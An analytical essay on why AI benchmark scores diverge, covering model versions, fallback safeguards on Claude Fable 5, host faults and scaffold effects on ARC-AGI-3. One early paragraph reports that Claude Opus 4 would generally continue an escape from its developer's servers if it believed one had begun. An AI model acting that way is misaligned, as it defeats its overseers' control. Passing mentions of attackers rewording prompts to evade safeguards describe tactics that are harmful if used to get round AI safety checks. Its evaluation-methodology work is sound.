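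This only works if the developer knows how much late training can add, and the evidence suggests that this varies by subject. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4 and found that some did better on tests related to biological and other weapons, others on cyberattacks or autonomous work. A margin wide enough for one ability may therefore be too narrow for another, and the final checkpoint isn't necessarily the most capable in every subject, so Anthropic gave its leadership the scores from all the snapshots. LeCun described Meta drawing on several versions too. This practice misleads customers, who can't get all those scores in one model, but it is prudent in a risk assessment, where the developer wants to avoid missing an ability.

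An early result is a weaker guide to behaviour than to ability, in either direction, because developers try to change behaviour until the last moment and only sometimes succeed. Anthropic reports that later training greatly reduced the problem with harmful system prompts. But it also found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already started one. Anthropic trained against this only very late, and the behaviour was still largely present in the final model. An early checkpoint can therefore help rule out an ability by a wide margin, but a claim about the released model's behaviour requires testing that model.

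### The checks in order

Two testers can begin by exchanging exact version identifiers, which takes little effort. Some identifiers refer to different versions over time. *Version Drift*, by tairc, points out that Google's "latest" names switch to each new release, whereas OpenAI offers dated snapshots. For Maverick, this check would have been enough to reveal the difference, because the arena's model was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and the released one was "Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct". An identifier shows which model a tester requested, but it doesn't prove which weights the servers ran, and a checkpoint that the developer used only internally may have no public identifier.

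The next item is the date of access, ideally for every run. A test of "o1" on 10 December 2024 can't have used the version launched a week later, while a test on 20 December may have. Dates can rule out versions that didn't exist yet, but they can't show that a model stayed the same between two tests. Tairc cites a study in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found substantial differences on tasks such as mathematics and writing code. As outsiders, they couldn't tell how much of the difference came from new weights and how much from other changes to the service.

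A cryptographic hash of the weights is much stronger evidence, if the developer can provide one. A hash function turns a file into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string. A developer can publish the hash of the checkpoint it tested without revealing the weights, then publish another hash at release. If the two match, the weights are the same. Anyone can check this for an open-weight model.

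But a hash can't show how much two versions differ. Storing the same model at lower numerical precision changes the hash completely, although the model may behave almost identically. With a closed model, the evaluator also needs attestation from the hardware to confirm that the servers are running the file that matches the published hash.

If there is no usable hash, both sides can run the same small set of test prompts several times with the same settings and compare the answers. Anthropic warns that answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, so the two sides shouldn't expect exact matches. Scores also vary. When researchers submitted the same checkpoint to Arena twice, it received ratings of 1069 and 1054.

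The best prompts for this check are those that two versions would answer in visibly different ways. They needn't come from the disputed benchmark. If one checkpoint solves 60% of attempts and another 70%, each side needs roughly 350 attempts for a good chance of detecting the difference. But if one version uses emoticons in 80% of its answers and the other in 10%, twenty answers each are plenty. The two sides should agree on the prompts only after the developer has fixed the version, so that nobody can tune a model to match. A clear difference shows that something has changed, though it could be a hidden system prompt rather than the weights. Similar answers make a large change less likely, but two checkpoints can answer fifty prompts similarly and still differ on the disputed ability.

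The last check is to retest after release, as ARC Prize did with o3. To save money, the evaluator can first rerun a sample of tasks and repeat the whole benchmark only if the results have changed. The retest directly measures the model customers can use, at least until the developer's next update, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. A lower score also doesn't prove the weights have changed, because the public product may have safeguards that the earlier checkpoint lacked.

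## Checking what stood between the evaluator and the model

Two testers can request the same checkpoint and still get different results, because other software handles the requests and the answers. The developer's safeguards may block a request or pass it to another model. The host may cut an answer short or ignore a setting. None of this changes the checkpoint's weights, so comparing version identifiers or hashes won't reveal the difference.

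### Claude Fable 5 and its substitute

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It adds extra safeguards to the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which the company kept from general release. Classifiers screened each prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or the engineering of AI models, and stopped any prompt they flagged from reaching Fable 5.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that flagged prompts were handled differently depending on how the tester had connected. In Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 automatically answered in place of Fable 5. These apps include Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which some evaluators used as their scaffold. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, but the answer looked like any other, so an evaluator who read only the answers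 would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Through the API, a flagged prompt was refused. The evaluator could then count the task as a failure or turn on an option that retried refused prompts on Opus 4.8.

The switch could also happen partway through a long task, as it did in Anthropic's own tests on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard refused a request and Opus 4.8 took over, according to Digital Applied (2026), which cites the system card. Anthropic's published score for Fable 5 therefore also combined the work of both models. Fable 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5, which Anthropic attributed to these fallbacks, but independent evaluators couldn't check this because they had no access to Mythos 5.

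At launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that users couldn't see. When a request looked like work on frontier language models, the model still answered, but less effectively. The original system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed the methods: changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or retraining a small part of the model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It dropped the safeguard within 48 hours, then revised the card to describe one that switches to an Opus model. Few benchmarks would have triggered the original version, but a test of AI research skills might have, and evaluators could not have detected it by searching their logs.

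### How evaluators scored the blocked tasks

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before release with the fallback to Opus 4.8 turned on, and published scores that blended the two models' results. Fable 5 came first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 64.9, about five points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fallback occurred on about 8% of the index's tasks, mostly science questions, while Anthropic had said it occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both figures can be right, since benchmarks contain far more graduate-level science than ordinary conversations do.

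On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, Fable 5 scored 53%, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8. Fable 5 was blocked on 9% of the questions, and Opus 4.8 answered those in its place. Apart from chance, the whole lead therefore came from the other 91%, where it must have been nearly 8 points. The blended score slightly understated the gap between the two models.

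Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional and academic tasks, published scores both with fallback and with every refusal counted as a failure. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that it turned on fallback because the API refused so many requests, especially on biology and cybersecurity. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallback and ranked second. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. The overall Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. Someone choosing a model for office work could ignore that difference, but a chemist who looked only at the index would have missed how often Fable 5 refused to answer.

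A third approach was to separate the two models' work. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,490 long professional tasks from 55 fields, of which only 150 are public. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and that Opus 4.8 took over partway through those. They compared models on the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone and also gave a composite score.

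Refusal rates varied widely between tests. A chart in the Batch article shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, so any ProgramBench score reported for Fable 5 measures only Opus 4.8. Endor Labs, a software security company, tested Fable 5 on 200 security-related coding tasks and saw no refusals. An evaluator therefore can't use the refusal rate from one benchmark to correct the score on another.

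### Separating two models in one score

When a fallback model answers some of the tasks, the published score is a weighted average:

*observed score = (1 − f) × score on the model's own answers + f × score on fallback answers*

Here *f* is the share of tasks in which the fallback model produced some or all of the answer. If the evaluator counts refusals as failures, the last term is zero.

Two published scores can be enough to narrow down *f*, the share of questions that went to Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 itself correctly answered 55.56% of all questions, and Opus 4.8's correct answers added the other 37.62 points of the blended score. Each model must have received at least the questions it got right, so *f* is between 37.62% and 44.44%. Fable 5 therefore scored between 89% and 100% on the questions that reached it. The 55.56% is a very poor measure of how much science the model knows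 because it depends heavily on how many questions the classifiers diverted.

The calculation is exact when the evaluator publishes the number of affected tasks, as Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does for the successor that Anthropic released in September. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 served as its fallbacks. The last column below follows from the published figures:

| | Share with fallback | Score with fallback | Fallback tasks as failures | Score on own answers |
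|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 38–44% | 93.18% | 55.56% | 89–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 8.6% (23 of 267) | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74.4% (195 of 262) | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

Three testers could publish scores of 11%, 23% and 42% for "Fable 5.1" from the same set of SRE Bench runs without any of them making a mistake. Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, which is 42%. Another 195 tasks involved a fallback, and 32 of those succeeded. Across all 262 tasks, the score is 23% if the fallback successes count and 11% if they don't.

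The figures for Agents' Last Exam are less consistent. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over, and its composite score was 22.0%. With *f* at 35%, the formula gives 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or about 21.0%. To get 22.0%, *f* would have to be about 15%, or between 13% and 17% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

The percentages probably don't all refer to the same tasks or the same measure. The 35% may include tasks that ended in a refusal and that the evaluators left out of the composite. It may also come from a different selection of tasks, since most of the benchmark is private. The composite may also mix two measures, since Sun and colleagues score each piece of work between 0 and 1 and also count full passes. In that case, it wouldn't follow the formula. Task counts would settle the question, but the Batch article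 doesn't give them. Until someone publishes them, the 35% is best left out of any correction to the score.

### Why blocked tasks aren't a random sample

A model's score on the tasks that weren't blocked may not reflect its ability on the full benchmark, because the classifiers block tasks by subject rather than at random. The remaining tasks contain less biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and the model may be better or worse at those subjects than at others. Fable 5.1's 42% on SRE Bench covers only the quarter of the tasks that no classifier blocked. The model could have scored much higher or lower on the other three quarters.

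An evaluator can check whether the tasks on which Fable 5 was blocked were as hard as the rest by looking at the scores of a model that wasn't blocked. On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 24.0% in the composite comparison. If the 24.0% covers all tasks, GPT-5.5 must have passed between 24% and 25% of the ones on which Fable 5 was blocked. Those tasks weren't unusually hard for GPT-5.5, so Fable 5's lower result on them probably came from the switch to a weaker model. But this check uses only one other model, and GPT-5.5 may have different strengths from Fable 5.

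This matters most in safety testing, because the classifiers block the subjects where a government or a developer wants to know the underlying model's ability. If the classifiers block every task in a cyberattack test, *f* is 1 and the result is Opus 4.8's score. To measure Fable 5 itself, the evaluator needs access with the classifiers switched off.

Anthropic's safeguards prevented anyone without special access from directly measuring Fable 5's abilities in the blocked subjects. In other subjects, evaluators who searched their logs could measure Fable 5 directly, so the Batch article went too far in concluding that the safeguards had made direct measurement impossible.

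### Safeguards that change after the test

Three days after the launch, GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its programming assistant, Copilot, following Anthropic's announcement that it had withdrawn the model. When Fable 5 returned, it had a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless programming requests more often. Mercor, which makes benchmarks of professional work, had tested the original version and now repeated its tests.

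The original scored 65.5% on APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) put it far ahead of every other model. The returning model scored 54.8%. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that almost all of the loss came from the half of the benchmark in which the model has to find faults using records from running systems, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. In the other half, which tests connecting pieces of software, the score fell by only 2 points. On a separate benchmark of professional services work, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 43.6% and 43.3%.

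This uneven pattern suggests that the classifier caused the drop, since a generally weaker model would probably have lost points everywhere. The formula gives a rough estimate of how often the classifier triggered a fallback. In June, Fable 5 had beaten Opus 4.8 by 26 points on the fault-finding half, so to lose 19.3 points through fallback alone, it would have had to hand over about 74% of the tasks. This estimate assumes that the blocked tasks were typical, that few fallbacks occurred in June and that Anthropic changed nothing else. The rate is high but plausible, because Fable 5.1 later had a similar one on SRE Bench.

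A score for a model behind safeguards needs a date, because the safeguards can change even if the checkpoint doesn't. Safeguards can also differ between models. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5, released in July, the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 lets users search source code for vulnerabilities. If Opus 5 beats Fable 5 on a test of that task, the difference in safeguards may be the whole reason.

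### Why ARC Prize declined to test

ARC Prize refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 at launch because the safeguards came with a condition that all users let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. ARC Prize requires every provider to agree to zero data retention, because its puzzles only work as a measure if developers haven't seen them. It has to send its semi-private tasks to outside servers, and it acknowledges that some may leak over time even with that agreement. It offered to publish results for Fable 5 if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators withheld their private prompts for the same reason, so they had fewer tasks for Fable 5 than for its competitors.

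Anthropic says it keeps the data because some attacks become visible only across many requests. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who rewords the same request hundreds of times, hoping that some version will get past the safeguards. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, and Anthropic deletes them after 30 days. There are exceptions. For example, if automated systems flag a conversation, approved reviewers may read it and Anthropic may keep it longer. The rule is therefore a greater risk for an evaluator with secret questions about biology or cyberattacks than for ARC Prize, which uses abstract puzzles.

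Anthropic partly relaxed its 30-day data retention rule in September 2026, after businesses in regulated industries complained. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that eligible customers could use Fable 5.1 with zero retention until a new system was ready. The new system keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage that the customer controls. The 30-day rule still applies to everyone else.

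ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The entry gives the model's release date, not the date ARC Prize ran the tests, and doesn't show what Anthropic agreed to. It has no score for ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cites ARC Prize as putting "Fable-class" models at around 20%. Fable 5.2, released in November, has scores on all three, including 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3.

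### What the host can change

Developers add safeguards deliberately, but most differences between hosts are faults or limits that nobody intended to affect a test. When Epoch AI compared hosts on GPQA-Diamond, all five open-weight models scored differently depending on the host. Epoch ran each combination of model and host four times. If a request still failed after three retries, it counted the question as wrong.

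Rate limits were one cause. A host that receives too many requests rejects some with an error message, which happened especially often when requests to the Chinese model GLM-4.6 went through the forwarding service OpenRouter. The mixture formula also applies here, with a fallback score of zero, so if a model answers 80% of questions correctly and the host permanently rejects 10% of requests, the score falls to 72%. Epoch counted errors as failures only because it wanted to compare hosts. For its public results, it reruns failed requests until the errors are gone, except in extreme cases. Two evaluators with different policies on errors could therefore get different scores from the same host on the same day.

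Some hosts cut replies off early, and some set a maximum length too low for the test. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA-Diamond, and Epoch dropped the hosts that didn't allow that many. Models tend to write most on the questions they find hardest, so a low limit mainly cuts off answers to hard questions. An evaluator who counts these answers as wrong will understate the model's ability, and one who leaves them out may overstate it.

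It is harder to notice when a setting doesn't reach the model, because every reply looks normal. An evaluator who had requested only high effort when testing gpt-oss on Amazon's servers would have published the score under the wrong effort level.

The format of the request can also affect scores. Many hosts accept requests in a common format that OpenAI introduced, which saves evaluators from writing new software for each host. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer format instead. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own format and the common one on tau-bench, a test in which the model deals with a simulated customer. A developer will naturally use the format that suits its model, while an outside evaluator testing dozens of models has good reason to use the common one.

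Hosts served new models noticeably worse than established ones, though they tend to fix the bugs over time. Outside evaluators want to publish soon after a release, when these bugs are most common. Meta blamed unstable hosting for Llama 4's uneven early results, and Epoch's experiments make that kind of explanation plausible. The developer's own API is the obvious reference point, but Epoch notes that it often has weaker data protection than other hosts. Evaluators with private questions may therefore avoid it.

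### The checks

Before comparing scores, the evaluator can search the complete logs for model switches, including any recorded outside the answer text. For each task, it should record whether a switch happened and at which step, because a model replaced in the final minute still did most of the work. In the same search, it can count empty replies, error messages and answers that stopped at a token limit. Logs can't reveal a safeguard that weakens answers without switching models, so the evaluator should also ask the developer in writing whether any such safeguard was active on the test dates.

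An evaluation report should show refusals separately. A full report gives the number of blocked tasks, the score with fallback, the score with blocked tasks counted as failures, and the score on the model's own answers. It also names the fallback model and gives another model's results on the blocked tasks and on the rest. Vals AI's report on Fable 5.1 already includes the first three items for the benchmarks with the clearest effects, and readers can work out the fourth. A report should also count host errors separately from refusals, because rerunning a task can fix a rate-limit error but usually not a refusal.

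Finally, the evaluator should reproduce a known score on the same host before testing anything new. A cheap benchmark with a result from the developer's own API is enough to expose a serious fault. Running it at two effort levels shows whether the effort setting reaches the model, provided that effort normally makes a difference on that benchmark. This check will miss small faults. Epoch's repeated runs of gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond varied by several points even with the same software, so a host that lowers the model's score by two points would look normal.

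## Comparing the scaffolds

Two testers can get very different scores from the same checkpoint on the same host if they use different scaffolds, the software that presents tasks to the model. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI objected to the scaffold behind its model's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

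ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and on every turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games: 25 public ones for demonstration, 55 semi-private ones for testing models on their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished.

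ARC Prize scores each level by dividing a typical human's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result. If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 14 gets 51%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. Because of the squaring, a scaffold that saves the model a modest number of actions can double its score.

ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. When it launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%.

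### What the standard scaffold discarded

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and ARC Prize measured it at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The score puzzled OpenAI because the same model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it looked through some of Sol's attempts and blames two features of the standard scaffold.

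The first concerned the private reasoning that Sol writes before each reply, which the scaffold discarded after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written alongside them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

The second was a limit on the conversation history. The scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, only about 42 grids fit. In a long game, Sol no longer had access to its early experiments.

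OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in ChatGPT and Codex. One keeps the model's reasoning between turns. The other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

The two headline figures compare both settings on with both settings off, so they don't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI also set its limit at 175,000 tokens rather than characters. It says this makes little difference because most of the text is grids, where each character is one token.

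### Whether Sol had beaten Opus 5

Five days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported OpenAI's 38.3% alongside it, but the two scores came from different games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists the 30.2% as a verified score, which ARC Prize measures on the semi-private games, whereas OpenAI used the public ones. ARC Prize also had little time to test Opus 5, so it ran the model only at high effort, while OpenAI ran Sol at maximum effort.

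A fair comparison would need Sol's score on the semi-private games with OpenAI's settings. With the standard scaffold, Sol's semi-private score was 59% of its public score. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, behind Opus 5. But the ratio may not hold. ARC Prize described the public games as easier than the semi-private ones in its technical paper, which fits Sol's scores, but describes them as harder in its current testing policy. OpenAI's result therefore didn't establish which model was better.

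The official comparison, 30.2% against 7.8%, may not have been fair either. The Decoder reported a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older kind of API for Sol that lacked features the Claude API already offered. If it had, the common scaffold would have put Sol at a disadvantage.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, replied that scaffolds made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, remained off limits. He said general-purpose API settings were acceptable if the developer hadn't created them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API user could turn them on. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers created "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable as long as testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

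### GPT-6 Astra with both scaffolds

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 2 September. This time ARC Prize ran the semi-private games with both scaffolds and at six levels of reasoning effort. Its standard scaffold carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The provider scaffold, which ARC Prize calls the "Provider Adapter", retains the private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and cost of each run. The last column is the difference between the two scores:

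| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider scaffold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

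The effect of reasoning effort depends heavily on the scaffold. Raising effort from none to max adds 27.5 points with the standard scaffold (62.7 − 35.2) but only 1.9 with the provider scaffold (98.6 − 96.7). Statisticians call this dependence an interaction. Because of it, testers can't correct a score for either factor by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. To correct the standard score for the scaffold, for example, they would have to add 36 points at max effort and 80 at low.

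Reasoning effort probably helped more with the standard scaffold because Astra had to reconstruct much of the game on every turn. With the provider scaffold, the gain was only 1.9 points partly because Astra had already scored 96.7% with no reasoning effort, which left 3.3 points to gain. On harder games, effort might matter with the provider scaffold too.

In the bottom row, where effort is set to "none", the provider scaffold added 61.5 points. If "none" means that Astra wrote no private reasoning, the scaffold had no reasoning to retain, so most of that gain would have come from compaction or some other difference in how the scaffold handled the history. Each setting's share of the gain could be quite different at higher effort levels.

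With the standard scaffold, Astra scored almost 18 points lower at low effort than at none, which doesn't fit the pattern. ARC Prize doesn't explain this result. It normally publishes a single run for each setting, so chance may have contributed.

The score that spread most widely was 99.9%, usually next to Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first comes from the provider scaffold and the second from the standard one, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same comparison. The 99.9% is also the best of six runs. (OpenAI's launch post, in which the company changed several other scores after publication, gave the figure as 99.99%.)

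Astra's 62.7% can fairly be compared with Sol's 7.8% because ARC Prize obtained both scores with the standard scaffold, on the semi-private games, at max effort. Astra's improvement over Sol was 55 points. The other 37 points of the apparent gain came from switching to the provider scaffold at its best effort level. Nobody has published the other fair comparison, with both models using the provider scaffold on the semi-private games.

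### Matching real use

OpenAI argues that a test should run a model the way people use it. It trains and deploys its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning creates conditions that are rare in OpenAI's own products.

Astra's results support this. The provider scaffold was cheaper at every effort level. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both scaffolds, ARC Prize found that the provider scaffold used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast. A customer who knew this would have little reason to choose the other scaffold.

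The comparison with humans supports the same conclusion. ARC Prize tries to give people and models the same test. A person playing one of these games remembers why they made their last move, but with the standard scaffold, Astra had access to its reasons only if it had written them in its notes. The standard scaffold therefore partly tested note-taking, a useful skill that the human testers were not scored on.

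OpenAI's argument is weaker when the purpose is to compare developers. In its post, OpenAI recommends that people who compare models rely on tests with its settings. Other developers manage long conversations in their own ways, so each model would need different software, and the results would partly reflect differences in that software. "Real use" also varies among OpenAI's own customers. OpenAI urges programmers to move from an older API to the newer one, and those who haven't moved may get results closer to the standard scaffold's.

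### Keeping human help out of the score

ARC Prize wants a minimal common interface so that results from different developers are comparable and people can't put their own understanding of the games into the scaffold. It demonstrated how human understanding can inflate scores with a scaffold that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. Its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another ARC Prize scaffold, the "Human Intelligence Harness", at 95.3%. By contrast, OpenClaw, an existing agent scaffold that ARC Prize adapted to the games and gave memory and code execution, scored 5.2% in May 2026.

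The most quoted evidence for this position comes from tests of Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds, let them see only three of the public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), and then tried the scaffolds on all 25. On a variant of TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On BP35, it scored 0% with and without the scaffold. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one, and *ARC-AGI-3* likewise concludes that gains on seen games don't carry over to unseen ones.

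But TR87 wasn't one of the three games that the researchers could see. So by the paper's own account, the Duke scaffold worked almost perfectly on one unfamiliar game and didn't help at all on another. Hand-built scaffolds can therefore be unreliable, which is a good reason to distrust a score from a few games, but this doesn't show that they only help on the games people built them for. Opus 4.6 also had to be able to read the grid and play through the interface to score 97.1%, so its 0% without a scaffold had some other cause.

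Astra's provider scaffold differs because it contains no strategies for the games, so human puzzle-solving built into the software can't explain the 99.9% score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) propose a more precise rule for separating the two kinds of help. Under this rule, a score supports a claim about a model only if the scaffold leaves the model every decision that the benchmark is meant to measure.

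Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark had failed this test. It asks an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service, retry failed requests and remove duplicates. In the original version, the scaffold did all of this. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The researchers then left these decisions to the models and checked the submitted records against the correct ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now ranged from 0.974 to zero. Both changes were necessary, because the original scoring rule gave invented records as much credit as real ones.

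ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure how well an agent explores, models its surroundings, sets goals and plans. A model does none of this itself when a scaffold replays human solutions, but it still has to do all of it when a scaffold only retains its reasoning and uses compaction. Memory is harder to classify because deciding which facts about a game are worth keeping could count as part of modelling it, and the standard scaffold tests this more strictly than the provider scaffold does.

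Chollet's rule is also hard to apply to scaffolds that combine general tools with some preparation for the games. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score for Opus 5 with an open-source toolkit for building agents. The toolkit let the model search a log of its moves and write programs, and the model wrote 734 scripts across 25 games. Strands describes the toolkit as the one its users deploy every day. However, the published code includes a program that saves the game board to a file, and instructions on how to format moves. These don't solve any puzzles, but they contain "knowledge about the benchmark format", which Chollet ruled out. Strands compares its result with the official 30.2%, but that score comes from the semi-private games, while the 25 games in Strands' test match the number of public ones. NVIDIA reports 100% for Opus 5 with its own agent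 system.

Testing models with the same minimal scaffold doesn't make them equally unfamiliar with the test, because a developer can still prepare the model itself. Opus 5 was the first record-holder that its developer built after ARC-AGI-3 became public, and The Decoder reports that its gains were much smaller on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning thought the difference was consistent with training on similar puzzles. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results didn't rule out a broad improvement in reasoning, and Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more widely, though less than on ARC-AGI-3.

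### Two scores with labels

ARC Prize settled the dispute by deciding to publish both scores and name the scaffold for each. It now treats one score as a comparison of models through the same minimal interface, and the other as a measure of how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The notes to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explain both labels.

This is a good solution because the evidence supports both uses. The provider score is more useful to a customer deciding whether Astra can handle long, unfamiliar tasks, while measuring progress from Sol to Astra requires the standard score, at least until somebody retests Sol. With the provider scaffold, every effort level also scores between 96.7% and 99.9%, so the results barely distinguish the levels and would be equally poor at distinguishing two strong models.

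Scaffold labels help only if they appear with the scores. ARC Prize's summary list of results gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the scaffold: 7.78% for GPT-5.6, 99.95% for GPT-6 and 100% for November's GPT-6.2. A reader who compares the first two scores will repeat the mistake that TNW had to correct.

The "standard" label is also more informative than "provider" because it refers to one published program. The features covered by "provider" differ between developers and may change after an update, so a provider score needs a list of the features that were on, along with the cost that Chollet asked for.

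### Scaffold effects on coding tests

ARC-AGI-3 may be an extreme case, because a game that runs for hundreds of turns depends unusually heavily on memory. Epoch AI found smaller differences between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, of up to 15 points, but these were still enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

Larger effects appear in a test of a skill that matters for cyberattacks. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Test*, gave AI agents the source code of real programs and asked them to find an input that would make the program take a particular path. Finding such inputs is one step in discovering security flaws. The table shows the share of tasks that four models solved when they could check how close each attempt had come:

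| Model | Terminus 2 (neutral scaffold) | Developer's own scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3.7% | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.0% | 13.3% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.7% | Not tested | 35.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.0% | Not tested | 41.7% |

Kimi-K2.6 and Qwen3.7-Max both did better in their developers' scaffolds than in the neutral one, as OpenAI's argument would predict. But both did even better in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. So a developer's scaffold is not always the best one for its model, and an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should try several. In a security test, the choice of scaffold could decide the conclusion. An evaluator who used only Terminus 2 would have reported that Kimi-K2.6 almost never succeeds, even though it can solve a third of the tasks.

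The ranking changed too, with GLM-5.2 beating DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Claude Code but losing to it in Terminus 2. With only 60 tasks and one attempt at each, chance could account for either result. Shi and colleagues also excluded runs that produced no valid score. They count one success for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2, so its 3.7% success rate must come from about 27 valid attempts, compared with 60 in Claude Code.

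Kimi-K2.6 achieved less in Terminus 2 than in its developer's scaffold, although it typically made more tool calls per task (242.5 versus 68), so the neutral scaffold didn't cut its work short. Zhang and colleagues found that scores also depended on the scaffold in tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test that comes with four scaffolds. Switching among them changed one model's average score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changed how the models ranked.

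### Scaffold effects on safety tests

Safety scores also depend on the scaffold, though less consistently. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and another used several agents. Average scores with both were within 2 points of those for direct answers. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. It lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points.

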